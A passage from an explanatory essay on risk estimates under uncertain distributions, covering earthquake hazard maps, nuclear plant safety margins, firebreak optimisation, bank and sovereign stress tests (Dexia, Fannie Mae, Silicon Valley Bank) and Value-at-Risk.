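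Longer records at first suggested the opposite error. Stein, Spencer and Brooks found that hazard maps for Italy greatly overpredicted the shaking in a 2,200-year historical catalogue, and thought the catalogue was the most likely cause. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, traced much of the discrepancy to unreliable equations for converting between the ground acceleration or velocity given by the maps and the effects, such as damage, described in old records. Seth Stein, a co-author of all these studies, told Northwestern University (2024), in *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*, that there now seemed to be "no fundamental problem" with the maps.

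Other critics remain unconvinced. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that nobody has validated the method by objective testing and that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics. *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps* checked the maps against 510 years of shaking. It found that a map with the same hazard everywhere, and maps with shuffled values, came closer than the official maps to the intended share of places where shaking exceeds the mapped level.

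The evidence does not show that hazard maps generally understate shaking. One reason may be that the probabilistic method already averages over uncertainty about where and how often earthquakes occur, much as a predictive distribution does. This averaging can't help when mapmakers give no weight to an earthquake that can occur, such as one of magnitude 9 off Tohoku. Centuries of moderate shaking also reveal little about the 1-in-10,000-year motions that matter for a nuclear plant.

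### Plants that survived

The 2011 earthquake shook the ground under Units 1 to 5 of Fukushima Daiichi much harder than the designers had assumed. The IAEA found no sign that the shaking caused notable damage to safety equipment, and the plant's own generators took over when the earthquake cut the external power supply. The tsunami that followed disabled the emergency power, the seawater cooling and most of the power supply to the instruments. The IAEA attributes the difference to ample safety margins for shaking and the lack of comparable margins for flooding.

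Other plants have also survived shaking beyond their design level:

- Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre in 2011. The shaking exceeded its design capacity and water flooded the basement of one reactor building, but the reactors shut down with no damage to their cores, as Taipei Times (2012) reported. An inspection team from IAEA (2012) called the plant "remarkably undamaged".
- At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2007, the estimated acceleration at the rock surface under Unit 1 reached 1,699 gals. A broken fire-extinguishing pipe flooded the Unit 1 reactor building, and the filled ground on the site shifted by up to 1.6 metres. Kansai told the Fukui court that in none of the five Japanese exceedances had the shaking caused a significant problem for vital safety equipment.
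- At North Anna in Virginia in 2011, an earthquake exceeded some of the levels in the plant's original licence. Safety systems worked and safety equipment was undamaged, according to the American regulator in NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012).

The judges in Fukui doubted that all the vital equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had escaped the damage. They also noted that a parliamentary inquiry suspected the earthquake had damaged Fukushima Daiichi before the tsunami arrived. The IAEA's later report found no indication of such damage.

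Taken at face value, the record shows six cases in which shaking exceeded the design level, and in none did it cause a safety system to fail. Exceeding the design level is therefore far from certain to cause failure. But six cases are too few to show that failure is rare. If the chance of failure in each case were 39 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no failure in any of the six.

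### What a margin does to the argument

Taleb and Douady's sentence treats the design level as the breaking point, but engineers usually build stronger than the design level requires, to allow for variations in materials, welding and maintenance. Kansai estimated that it could prevent severe fuel damage at its Ohi plant in shaking of up to 1,260 gals, 1.8 times the design motion. Engineers call such a limit a *cliff edge*.

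The table shows the effect of a margin when the stressor is normally distributed and the design level is three standard deviations above the average. The first structure breaks at the design level. The second breaks at 1.8 times that distance from the average, or 5.4 standard deviations. The third has an uncertain breaking point, which follows a normal distribution around 5.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The last columns show what happens if the stressor's spread is equally likely to be 20 per cent lower or higher than estimated.

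| Breaking point | Yearly failure probability, spread known | With 20 per cent doubt | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 318 | 2.3 |
| 5.4 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 590,000 | 51 |
| About 5.4, uncertain | 1 in 14,900 | 1 in 7,000 | 2.1 |

The margin makes failure far less likely, whether or not the engineer knows the spread. But the calculated risk for the second structure is much less reliable, as it is for any distant threshold. When the spread is known, uncertainty about strength multiplies the risk by about 2,000. Uncertainty about the stressor then adds relatively little, because most failures now happen when the structure is weaker than expected.

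The third structure's probability of failure is 1 − Φ(m/√(s² + c²)), where m is the average breaking point, s is the spread of the stressor and c is the spread of the breaking point. A change in s affects this probability less when c is large.

Gradual damage weakens the effect further. Houses in a town collapse at different intensities of shaking, so the expected damage is the average of the exceedance probabilities at many thresholds. Stein and colleagues show that weak masonry, brick, timber and reinforced concrete differ greatly in how much shaking they survive. Suppose a fifth of the houses collapse at each of one, two, three, four and five standard deviations. The expected share of houses lost per year is 3.66 per cent if the spread is known and 3.69 per cent if it is uncertain by 20 per cent. The increase is small because the weakest houses account for most of the losses, and uncertainty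 slightly lowers their chance of collapse while raising that of the stronger ones.

Flooding is closer to the single breaking point in Taleb and Douady's argument. Water does a generator no harm until it rises high enough to cover it, and then the generator stops. At Fukushima Daiichi, key safety equipment was neither in watertight compartments nor high enough to stay dry, so one wave disabled several layers of protection that engineers had intended to be independent.

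The Fukui court also objected to relying on margins. It held that if a structure survives more than its design load, this shows only that the uncertain factors, such as the quality of the materials, turned out well. The court is right that a margin already used up by weak welds can't also protect against a stronger earthquake. But repeated survival is also evidence about how strong such structures usually are, and the court gave it no weight.

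### Designs fitted to one distribution

A safety margin costs money, so a designer who trusts the distribution will be tempted to add protection only where the distribution shows a need for it. In *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that systems optimised against expected shocks are robust to those shocks but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected shocks. In their best-known example, a forest manager places firebreaks to minimise the expected loss from sparks, given the probability of a spark in each place.

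A forest with two districts of equal size, north and south, illustrates the trade-off. The north has 27 fires for every one in the south. Firebreaks divide each district into patches, and each fire burns one patch. The length of firebreak needed per square kilometre is inversely proportional to the square root of the patch area. For a fixed total length of firebreak, the expected loss is smallest when patch area is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the frequency of fires in the district. Patches in the south should therefore be nine times as large as those in the north.

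| Design, all with the same length of firebreak | Loss per 28 fires as forecast (km²) | Loss if the frequencies are reversed (km²) | Largest fire (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patches | 63 | 63 | 2.25 |
| Smallest expected loss | 36 | 244 | 9 |
| Smallest expected squared loss | 40 | 132 | 4.8 |

The optimised forest loses 43 per cent less than the forest with equal patches if the forecast is right. If the fires move south, it loses almost four times as much. The designer has moved protection away from places that seemed safe, so an error about those places does more harm than it would in an unoptimised forest. This differs from the sea wall example, where the cause is convexity in the scale of a distribution.

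The last row of the table shows a manager who dislikes large fires more than in proportion to their size, and therefore minimises the average of the squared loss. This raises the loss by 11 per cent when the forecast is right, but nearly halves both the largest fire and the loss when the forecast is wrong. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved the forest model mathematically in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. They found that optimisation produces a power law of losses, and that adding risk aversion cuts off its tail, making disastrously large events much rarer. This kind of risk aversion still relies on the forecast, and the manager in the example would have done better with equal patches once the fires had moved.

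A protected town can become more exposed in a similar way. The $1.6 billion breakwater at Kamaishi, on the Tohoku coast, collapsed in the 2011 tsunami. According to Stein and colleagues, 935 people died in the city, many of whom could have left after the warnings but believed they were safe.

### Revising the estimates

The plans for the rebuilt coast rely less on a single threshold. Walls high enough to stop another wave like the one in 2011 would have cost too much, so planners chose walls of about 12 metres, designed for the largest tsunamis expected every 200 to 300 years. Land-use rules, better warnings and evacuation are meant to limit the harm from larger ones. Japanese nuclear regulations that took effect in 2013 require plants to have stronger measures against a single event disabling all safety functions, and require a new evaluation of earthquake and tsunami hazards. The IAEA recommends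 repeating such evaluations periodically and acting promptly on the results, which TEPCO had failed to do.

Official forecasts have also begun to include their uncertainty. In September 2025 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee revised its forecast for a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough, south of Tohoku, which had been about 80 per cent within 30 years. The committee now gives a range of 60 to 90 per cent or more, from a model that uses the uplift of a harbour in past earthquakes, and a range of 20 to 50 per cent, from a model that uses only the dates of those earthquakes. The ranges differ because of the choice of model, and new data will not settle the difference soon, because great earthquakes in the trough happen roughly a century or more apart.

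## Stress tests of banks and public debt

Regulators can't test a working bank until it fails, as engineers can with a sample beam, so they run *stress tests*. They describe a severe recession or market crash, estimate a bank's losses, and calculate how much capital it would have left. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators usually express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank passes if this ratio stays above a minimum.

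A stress test gives the loss from one shock, or from a few, but no information about the loss from a slightly larger one. Suppose two banks each have capital worth 10 per cent of their assets, and each calculates what it would lose if share prices fell.

| Fall in share prices | Bank A's loss (% of assets) | Bank B's loss (% of assets) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 15% | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 12 |

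If the regulator tests only a 15 per cent fall, both banks pass with the same result. A 20 per cent fall would leave Bank A with 4 per cent and bankrupt Bank B. If the next fall is equally likely to be 10 or 20 per cent, the average is the 15 per cent the regulator tested, but Bank B has a 50 per cent chance of failing.

### A second-order test

Taleb and Douady suggest asking a bank that has tested a 15 per cent fall in the stock market to repeat the calculation for falls of 10 and 20 per cent. If the larger fall adds more to the loss than the smaller one takes away, they conclude that the bank has hidden risks in the tail. Bank B loses 1 point less in the smaller fall and 8 points more in the larger one. They propose a similar check for airports. If 10 per cent more traffic lengthens journeys by much more than 10 per cent less traffic shortens them, the airport is too tightly optimised.

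They turn the comparison into a ratio. If f(p) is the loss when some parameter has the value p, and Δp is a change in that parameter, then

H = ½[f(p + ½Δp) + f(p − ½Δp)] / f(p).

A ratio of 1 means that the response is linear over that range. A ratio above 1 means that a calculation with p held fixed understates the harm. The ratio is 1 for Bank A and about 1.9 for Bank B. The multiples given earlier for a normal stressor are the same kind of ratio, with the failure probability as f and the standard deviation as p. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the ratio was 2.3.

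Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), use a difference instead:

H = ½[f(α + Δ) + f(α − Δ)] − f(α).

Here α is the shock in the original stress test, and Δ is a multiple of the variable's *mean deviation*, its average distance from its mean. If f is the capital a bank has left, a negative H means the bank is fragile, and an H of zero means it is robust in this formal sense.

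The difference is easier to interpret than the ratio. Bank B has 7, 6 or −2 per cent of capital left after the three falls. The ratio is 0.4 when calculated from these figures and 1.9 when calculated from the bank's losses, so a reader has to know which was used. The difference is −3.5 points for capital and +3.5 for losses, so only the sign changes. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the central result is close to zero.

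Taleb and colleagues describe several reasons why a bank's losses can grow more than proportionally as a shock gets larger. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorised positions and sold about $70 billion of stock-index futures in three days. Its own selling pushed the price down, so it lost far more than it would have from ten $7 billion sales spread over weeks or months. Falling prices can also force many banks to sell at once, which lowers prices further. Regulation can make losses worse by encouraging traders to take risks just beyond the level that the regulator examines.

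### Twelve American banks

The IMF study applied the method to 12 large American banks, which it does not name. In its scenario, the economy barely grew from 2012 to 2016, which left output 10 percentage points below the IMF's forecast. The chance of such a slump was about 4 per cent, judging by advanced economies between 1980 and 2010. The scenario also included a 20 per cent fall in house prices and trading losses of about 1.5 per cent of total assets in the first year.

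Taleb and colleagues then recalculated each bank's capital ratio with conditions one and two mean deviations better and worse than in the scenario. They varied economic growth, credit growth, credit losses and income separately, then varied the last three together.

For Bank 1, the original scenario left a capital ratio of 1.639 per cent. If output ended one mean deviation (1.5 percentage points) lower, the ratio would be 0.373 per cent, and if it ended that much higher, 2.835 per cent. So

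H = (0.373 + 2.835)/2 − 1.639 = −0.035.

Bank 1 is only slightly fragile to growth. The worse growth itself lowers the bank's capital by 1.27 points, and the asymmetry lowers it by 0.035. With a shock of two mean deviations, H is −0.141, four times as large, as expected from a smooth curve. When the three other drivers all move two mean deviations together, H is −2.147.

That combined shock gave a negative H for all 12 banks. When the banks were ranked by this H instead of by the ordinary test, Bank 6 moved from second worst to tenth, and Bank 3 moved from seventh to second.

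| | Bank 3 | Bank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in capital ratio in the ordinary test (points) | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Total fall if all three drivers are one mean deviation worse | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Total fall if they are two mean deviations worse | 28.0 | 18.2 |
| Total fall if they are two mean deviations better | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| H for two mean deviations | −6.64 | −0.69 |

Bank 3 looks much safer than Bank 6 in the ordinary test, about equally exposed when conditions are one deviation worse, and far more exposed when they are two deviations worse. A regulator who saw only the first row would worry more about Bank 6, even though Bank 3 is more exposed in a deep enough slump.

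H alone would also mislead a regulator, because it measures curvature and ignores the level of the loss. Bank 10 had the worst result in the ordinary test, a fall of 18.6 points, but ranked only sixth on H. If conditions were two deviations worse, its capital ratio would fall by 31.7 points, more than any other bank's except Bank 2's. A regulator would learn more from the outcomes at all three points than from H.

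Some of the curvature comes from assumptions in the model. For example, the model assumes that lenders charge a bank more as its capital falls, and that they raise the rate faster once capital is low. Other assumptions work in the opposite direction. When a bank writes off bad loans, it has fewer assets for its capital to support, so its capital ratio rises. This gave Bank 11 a slightly positive H for the growth shock.

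### Seven governments' debts

The same study examined the net public debt of seven advanced economies. It assumed that growth from 2012 to 2016 would be 2 percentage points a year below the IMF's forecast, then shifted growth up and down from that level by one and two times each country's mean deviation. Because higher debt is harmful, a positive H here indicates fragility.

| Country | Change in debt in the central scenario (points of GDP) | Further change, growth two mean deviations lower | Further change, growth two mean deviations higher | H |
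|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.2 | +28.6 | −26.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 13.5 | +27.1 | −23.7 | 1.7 |
| C | 20.9 | +33.2 | −29.5 | 1.9 |
| D | 29.6 | +37.9 | −34.3 | 1.8 |
| E | 28.1 | +60.2 | −51.5 | 4.4 |
| F | 34.5 | +83.6 | −68.7 | 7.4 |
| G | 23.7 | +80.1 | −63.1 | 8.5 |

Debt responded non-linearly in all seven countries. Country G ranks fifth in the central scenario but first on H. Taleb and colleagues suggest that a government with a high H may have less room to run deficits in a recession. A high H can mean a sharply curved response, volatile growth or both, because the size of each country's shocks depends on how much its growth has varied in the past. In every country, the asymmetry is small compared with the direct effect of growth. Country A's debt, for example, could be about 27 points higher or lower than in the central scenario, while the curvature adds only 1.1 points to its average.

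The curve comes partly from the arithmetic of debt. Each year, the ratio of debt to GDP is multiplied by (1 + i)/(1 + g), where i is the interest rate and g is GDP growth, both including inflation. The government then adds its deficit before interest, which usually grows in a recession as tax revenue falls and benefit payments rise. Suppose a government owes 100 per cent of GDP, pays 4 per cent interest and otherwise balances its budget. After five years, it owes 110.2 per cent of GDP if GDP grows by 2 per cent a year, 121.7 per cent if GDP doesn't grow, and 134.6 per cent if GDP shrinks by 2 per cent a year. These figures give an H of 0.7.

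But lenders may charge more interest when GDP shrinks. If they raise the rate to 5 per cent in that case, the debt reaches 141.2 per cent and H rises to 4.0, more than five times its earlier value. The IMF study held interest rates fixed, so its results exclude the debt spirals it gives as an example of dangerous curvature.

### What the second-order test can miss

The method can find only the curvature in the bank's or government's model, so it misses any caused by variables the model leaves out. Taleb and Douady play this down by arguing that models usually have too many variables rather than too few. Taleb and colleagues point out that the test may reveal curvature nobody meant to build into a model, but this could equally be a fault in the model or a feature of the world.

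The IMF study also states conditions much like those Taleb and Douady set for their own measure. One is that the curve should not bend one way and then the other, but Bank B's does. Suppose it loses 1.5 per cent of its assets if share prices fall by 5 per cent. A second-order test centred on a 10 per cent fall then averages losses of 1.5 and 4 per cent, which gives 2.75, slightly less than the 3 per cent lost at the centre. By this test, uncertainty would mildly help the bank, although a 20 per cent fall would bankrupt it. Repeating the test further out would find the sudden jump in losses, but Taleb and colleagues say there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

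H also gives no probability. Regulators can use it to rank Bank 3 above Bank 6 in fragility, but to work out how much capital Bank 3 needs, they still have to decide how bad a slump the bank should survive.

In the abstract of the 2012 version of their paper, Taleb and Douady claimed that the method "outperforms stress testing", and in the text they called stress testing "something that has never worked in history". The abstract listed with the 2013 publication has the more modest claim that the method "improves on stress testing", which is fairer because the method needs a stress test to start from. Neither this paper nor the IMF study checked whether banks with a bad H were more likely to fail.

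### Dexia

Taleb and Douady cite Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, as an example of risk that a stress test failed to reveal. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates stress tests in the European Union, published its results in mid-July 2011. Dexia began to break up in early October, almost three months later, though Taleb and Douady write that it ran into trouble "a few days after" passing the test.

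Dexia had passed by a wide margin. According to the EBA's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* (2011), its capital ratio would fall from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, against a pass mark of 5 per cent. Only 11 of the 90 banks had a higher ratio in that scenario.

*Dexia* (2013), a report by France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes, explains how the bank's protection against rising interest rates drained its cash. Dexia had used swaps, contracts that in its case lost value when rates fell. In the summer of 2011, frightened investors bought German government bonds, which pushed long-term rates down. Dexia had to deposit more and more cash as security with the other parties to its swaps, reaching over €46 billion by early October. For every further fall of 0.1 percentage points, it had to deposit another €1.2 billion.

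Dexia was losing other sources of cash at the same time. Rating agencies had threatened to downgrade it that spring, and over the summer it lost €22 billion of unsecured short-term funding. According to *Commission Decision of 25 July 2012 on measure SA.34440 (12/C)* (2012), Dexia had also just announced a quarterly loss of almost €4 billion, and customers in Belgium and Luxembourg withdrew deposits on a massive scale in October.

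The EBA had tested a different scenario, in which interest rates rose (EBA, 2011). The test produced a capital ratio, which does not show whether a bank can raise cash at short notice. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* notes that the test also assumed a balance sheet fixed as of December 2010, which does not allow for lenders withdrawing their funding.

The second-order test would probably have missed the problem too. It moves rates slightly up and down around a scenario in which they rise, so it never reaches a large fall. Dexia's response to rates was also close to a straight line, at €1.2 billion for each tenth of a point, so there was little curvature to detect. Dexia failed because the test left out a variable, which is the one kind of error that Taleb and Douady say their method cannot detect.

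The Cour des comptes found that passing the stress tests reassured Dexia, the governments backing it and the European Commission that the bank could bear the risk of the debt crisis getting worse. In the 2010 test, supervisors knowingly applied losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, but Dexia held most of its government bonds outside its trading book. Dexia passed again in 2011, after supervisors corrected this.

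Dexia's chief executive, Pierre Mariani, said "We never had a problem of solvency but one of liquidity", the Mail & Guardian reported. But France and Belgium put a further €5.5 billion of capital into the bank at the end of 2012, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans. A 1992 law gave them their own regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, and required it to use a stress test to set their capital requirements. When the test took effect in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both met it comfortably in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion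 from the Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, perhaps partly because the law required it to publish the whole model, which made any change laborious. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted.

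Using OFHEO's own scenario, the three economists calculated the losses that different versions of the model would have predicted when the government took over.

| Model | Predicted loss (% of loan balances) |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70 |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, loan documents and local unemployment added | 3.70 |

The legal minimum capital for these guarantees was 0.45 per cent. The original model predicted losses above that level only in the quarter of the takeover, while the re-estimated model predicted them about three quarters earlier.

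OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. It assumed that house prices would fall by 11 per cent from their peak, but they fell by 18 per cent. Worse, it assumed that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. With the actual fall in prices and the fullest model, the companies would have looked short of capital two years before they failed. Frame and colleagues do not regard the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, because the extra capital needed to ensure that the companies never failed might cost more than it was worth.

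A second-order test on house prices would have used the same outdated model. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60 per cent. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Recalculating with the old estimates could not have shown that the response had become much steeper for the riskiest loans.

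Even the improved versions gave little warning before 2006, because the test considered only loans that the companies already held. OFHEO had debated whether to include future loans and decided against it, since nobody knew what they would be like. This made the test simpler, but it left out the loans made in 2006 and 2007, which accounted for more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008.

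### The tests of 2009 and the case for more scenarios

The best-known successful stress test is the American one of 2009. Regulators examined the 19 largest banking companies during the financial crisis, and by most accounts the results reduced doubts about which of them were sound. Like the European tests, it used only one baseline and one adverse scenario, as Taleb and colleagues note.

Frame and colleagues also consider the Treasury's backing critical to the stress test's success. A bank that came up short and could not raise money from investors was eligible for Treasury capital. Investors therefore did not need to believe the scenario was exactly right, since a bad result led to more capital rather than failure. A stress test with this backing can calm a panic even if its numbers are rough, so calming a panic is weak evidence that such tests predict which banks will fail.

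More scenarios would cover more of the possible shocks if they varied the right things. OFHEO tested two paths for interest rates, with the ten-year Treasury yield rising by up to three-quarters in one and falling by up to half in the other. It tested only one path for house prices, the source of the losses.

A *reverse stress test* starts from failure and works back to the shocks that could cause it, so the tester does not have to guess the right scenario. The IMF study's figures for Bank 1 give a rough example. In the original scenario, where output ends 10 points below the forecast, the bank's capital ratio is 1.6 per cent. If output ended 7 points below the forecast, the bank would just about keep the 4 per cent minimum that American regulators then required. Its capital would run out at about 12 points. A supervisor can then consider whether a 7-point shortfall is too likely to accept.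 Ben-Haim's measure of robustness is similar, since it is the largest error a design can tolerate before it breaks a requirement.

For Dexia, a tester would have asked what could exhaust its cash. A fall of one percentage point in long-term rates would have required about €12 billion of extra collateral on its swaps. Adding the €22 billion of lending that disappeared over the summer gives €34 billion. A tester in 2010 would not have known which risks to add up, but starting from a cash shortage would at least have directed attention to the swaps, which a test of capital ratios did not do.

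### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds when rates were low, and these lost value as rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw about $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

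The US Federal Reserve was due to include Silicon Valley Bank in its stress test for the first time in 2024. Earlier inclusion would probably not have helped much, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were recessions with low or falling interest rates, which raise the value of bonds. Losses on bonds that the bank planned to keep also did not count against its regulatory capital. Dexia had faced the opposite mismatch, since its stress test assumed rising rates and rates fell during its crisis.

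For an ordinary bond, H is positive, which seems reassuring. A bond that pays 100 in ten years and nothing before then is worth 82.0 at an interest rate of 2 per cent, 67.6 at 4 per cent and 55.8 at 6 per cent. The second rise in rates lowers the bond's value by less than the first, so H at 4 per cent is +1.4, even though the bond loses nearly a third of its value as rates go from 2 to 6 per cent. (Most of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were backed by mortgages, and their value can curve the other way because homeowners repay more slowly when rates rise.) The dangerous curvature came from the bank's depositors, who stayed while the losses were growing and then left almost all at once. A second-order test could have found this only if the model had included a run on the bank.

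In 2024 the Federal Reserve added an exploratory analysis in which interest rates rose while banks suddenly had to pay much more for their deposits. This analysis did not affect how much capital banks had to hold.

### Current tests

The Federal Reserve's main test still uses a single severe recession. The 2026 test covered 32 large banks over nine quarters (Federal Reserve, *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, 2026). In its scenario, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 39 per cent (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). The banks lost more than $708 billion, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve (2026) concluded that they could withstand such a recession.

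In 2025, the fall was 1.8 points for 22 banks. The Federal Reserve said this was smaller than in recent years partly because of "unintended volatility" in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). Compared with 2025, larger loan losses and falls in the value of bonds made the 2026 result worse by 0.4 points, but higher net interest income improved it by 0.5, as the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to the path of interest rates in the scenario rather than to safer lending. Recalculating the test with higher and lower rates would show how far the result depends on that path.

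Normally the results set each bank's *stress capital buffer*, extra capital that depends on its losses in the test. In 2026 the Federal Reserve left the existing buffers in place while it sought public comments on its models. RegReport quotes its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, as saying that this would give it a chance to correct any deficiencies. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes, though OFHEO's experience suggests that a public model can become harder to change.

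The EBA runs its test every two years. In 2025 it gave 64 banks a common scenario in which the European Union's economy shrank by about 6 per cent over three years, and the banks calculated the effects with their own models under common rules. Their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12 per cent. The EBA no longer sets a pass mark, and supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital to ask of each bank.

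The EBA held no such test in 2026. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, chose a reverse stress test for that year. It asked 110 banks to identify geopolitical events that could reduce their capital ratios by at least 3 percentage points. This approach suits risks that differ from bank to bank, but a bank that overlooks a risk will also leave it out of its answer.

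## Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

To calculate Value-at-Risk (VaR), a bank chooses a probability, such as 1 per cent a day, and works out a threshold that its losses should exceed no more often than that. A stress test instead gives the loss from a chosen shock, without a probability. Banks use VaR to limit their traders' positions, and regulators have used it to set the capital that banks hold against trading losses. Like the height of a sea wall, VaR depends on an assumed distribution, but a bank gets a new observation every trading day, so it can count how often losses pass the threshold.

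### How a bank calculates it

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares whose daily price changes have a standard deviation, or *volatility*, of 1 per cent. The standard deviation of the bank's daily profit or loss is then $1 million. If the changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the one-day 99 per cent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $2.33 million. The bank should lose more than that on 1 day in 100, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Over ten independent days the standard deviation is √10 times as large, so VaR rises to $7.36 million.

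Many banks avoid the normal curve by using *historical simulation*. They calculate what today's portfolio would have lost under the price changes of each of, say, the last 1,000 days. The 11th-largest of these losses is the 99 per cent VaR, since ten days were worse. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, report that 60 per cent of the American banks in one survey used this method.

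If conditions stay the same and the days are independent, losses exceed a VaR set by historical simulation at close to the intended frequency, whatever the shape of the tail. Suppose the VaR is the 11th-largest of 1,000 past losses. Tomorrow's loss is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the VaR with probability 11/1,001, or 1.1 per cent. With 250 past losses and the third-largest as the VaR, the probability is 3/251, or 1.2 per cent.

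### Small errors and large ones

The table shows how often losses exceed a 99 per cent VaR that a bank calculates from a normal curve, for different errors in the calculation.

| Error | Share of days on which losses pass VaR | Days per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5 |
| Mean and volatility estimated from 250 normal days | 1.07% | 2.7 |
| Losses follow a Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same volatility | 1.4% | 3.4 |
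| Volatility equally likely to be 20 per cent lower or higher | 1.4% | 3.5 |
| Volatility 20 per cent higher | 2.6% | 6.6 |
| Volatility 50 per cent higher | 6.0% | 15 |
| Volatility doubled | 12.2% | 31 |

The second row comes from the formula for short records given earlier. A year of daily data is enough to make that error small. Choosing a thin-tailed distribution when the tails are fat also causes little error at this level, but at the 99.9 per cent level the same mistake would multiply the frequency by more than six.

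Unbiased uncertainty about volatility, the case that Taleb and Douady had in mind, also has a modest effect here because the threshold is only 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. The bank is in much more trouble if volatility has risen since it made the estimate. If volatility doubles for five weeks, the bank should expect three losses beyond VaR in those 25 days, more than it would expect in an ordinary year.

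Historical simulation reacts slowly to a change in volatility. A month after volatility doubles, only 20 of the 1,000 days in the record reflect it, and the calculated VaR has typically risen by about 4 per cent when it should have doubled. With a 250-day record, it would have risen by about 17 per cent. A shorter record reacts faster but contains fewer extreme losses from which to estimate the quantile.

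Even in stable conditions, the size of the VaR loss is harder to estimate than how often losses exceed it. Danielsson and Zhou resampled the returns of American shares from 1926 to 2014 to measure how much estimates of a 99 per cent VaR vary. With 300 days of data, 99 per cent of the estimates fell between 0.65 and 1.49 times the central figure. With 5,000 days, or 20 years, the range was still 0.84 to 1.20. They also simulated independent returns with a tail exponent of 2.5, for which they knew the true VaR. With 300 days, the estimates ranged from 0.61 to 2.46 times that value.

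They calculated that, with 1,000 days of data, a VaR estimate at the low end of its 95 per cent sampling range has a true exceedance probability of about 1.62 per cent. The tail exponent cancels out of this calculation, as it did when Gerrard and Tsanakas compared insurers with exponential and Pareto losses.

### Losses just past the quantile

VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Taleb and colleagues describe how a trader can exploit this. If a regulator requires capital against losses with a 5 per cent probability, a trade with a 4 per cent probability of a large loss may escape the requirement.

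Suppose a trade earns $1 million with a probability of 96 per cent and loses $20 million with a probability of 4 per cent. Its 95 per cent VaR shows no loss, because the trade loses money less than 5 per cent of the time. The trader's pay may make the trade more attractive. A trader who receives a tenth of any profit and no penalty for losses has an expected bonus of $96,000, whether the bad outcome costs the bank $20 million or $200 million.

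The same trade shows how the VaR of a combined position can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two desks of the bank each hold one such trade, with independent outcomes. Each desk reports a VaR of zero or less. But the chance that at least one trade loses money is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, so the 95 per cent VaR of the two together is $19 million. A bank that limits each desk's VaR separately could therefore take on a large risk while every desk stays within its limit.

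Philippe Artzner and colleagues made this objection in 1999. They listed the properties that a *coherent* measure of risk should have, one of which is that the measured risk of two portfolios combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. VaR does not always satisfy this rule. Danielsson and Zhou reply, citing earlier work by Danielsson, that VaR is coherent as long as the variance of returns is finite. The two trades above have finite variances and still break the rule, so the reply can hold only for some distributions, such as those whose tails decline smoothly. Ordinary share portfolios may well have such tails. Portfolios of sold options and loans, which pay a little most of the time and lose a lot occasionally, are more likely to break the rule.

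### Many sellers, one signal

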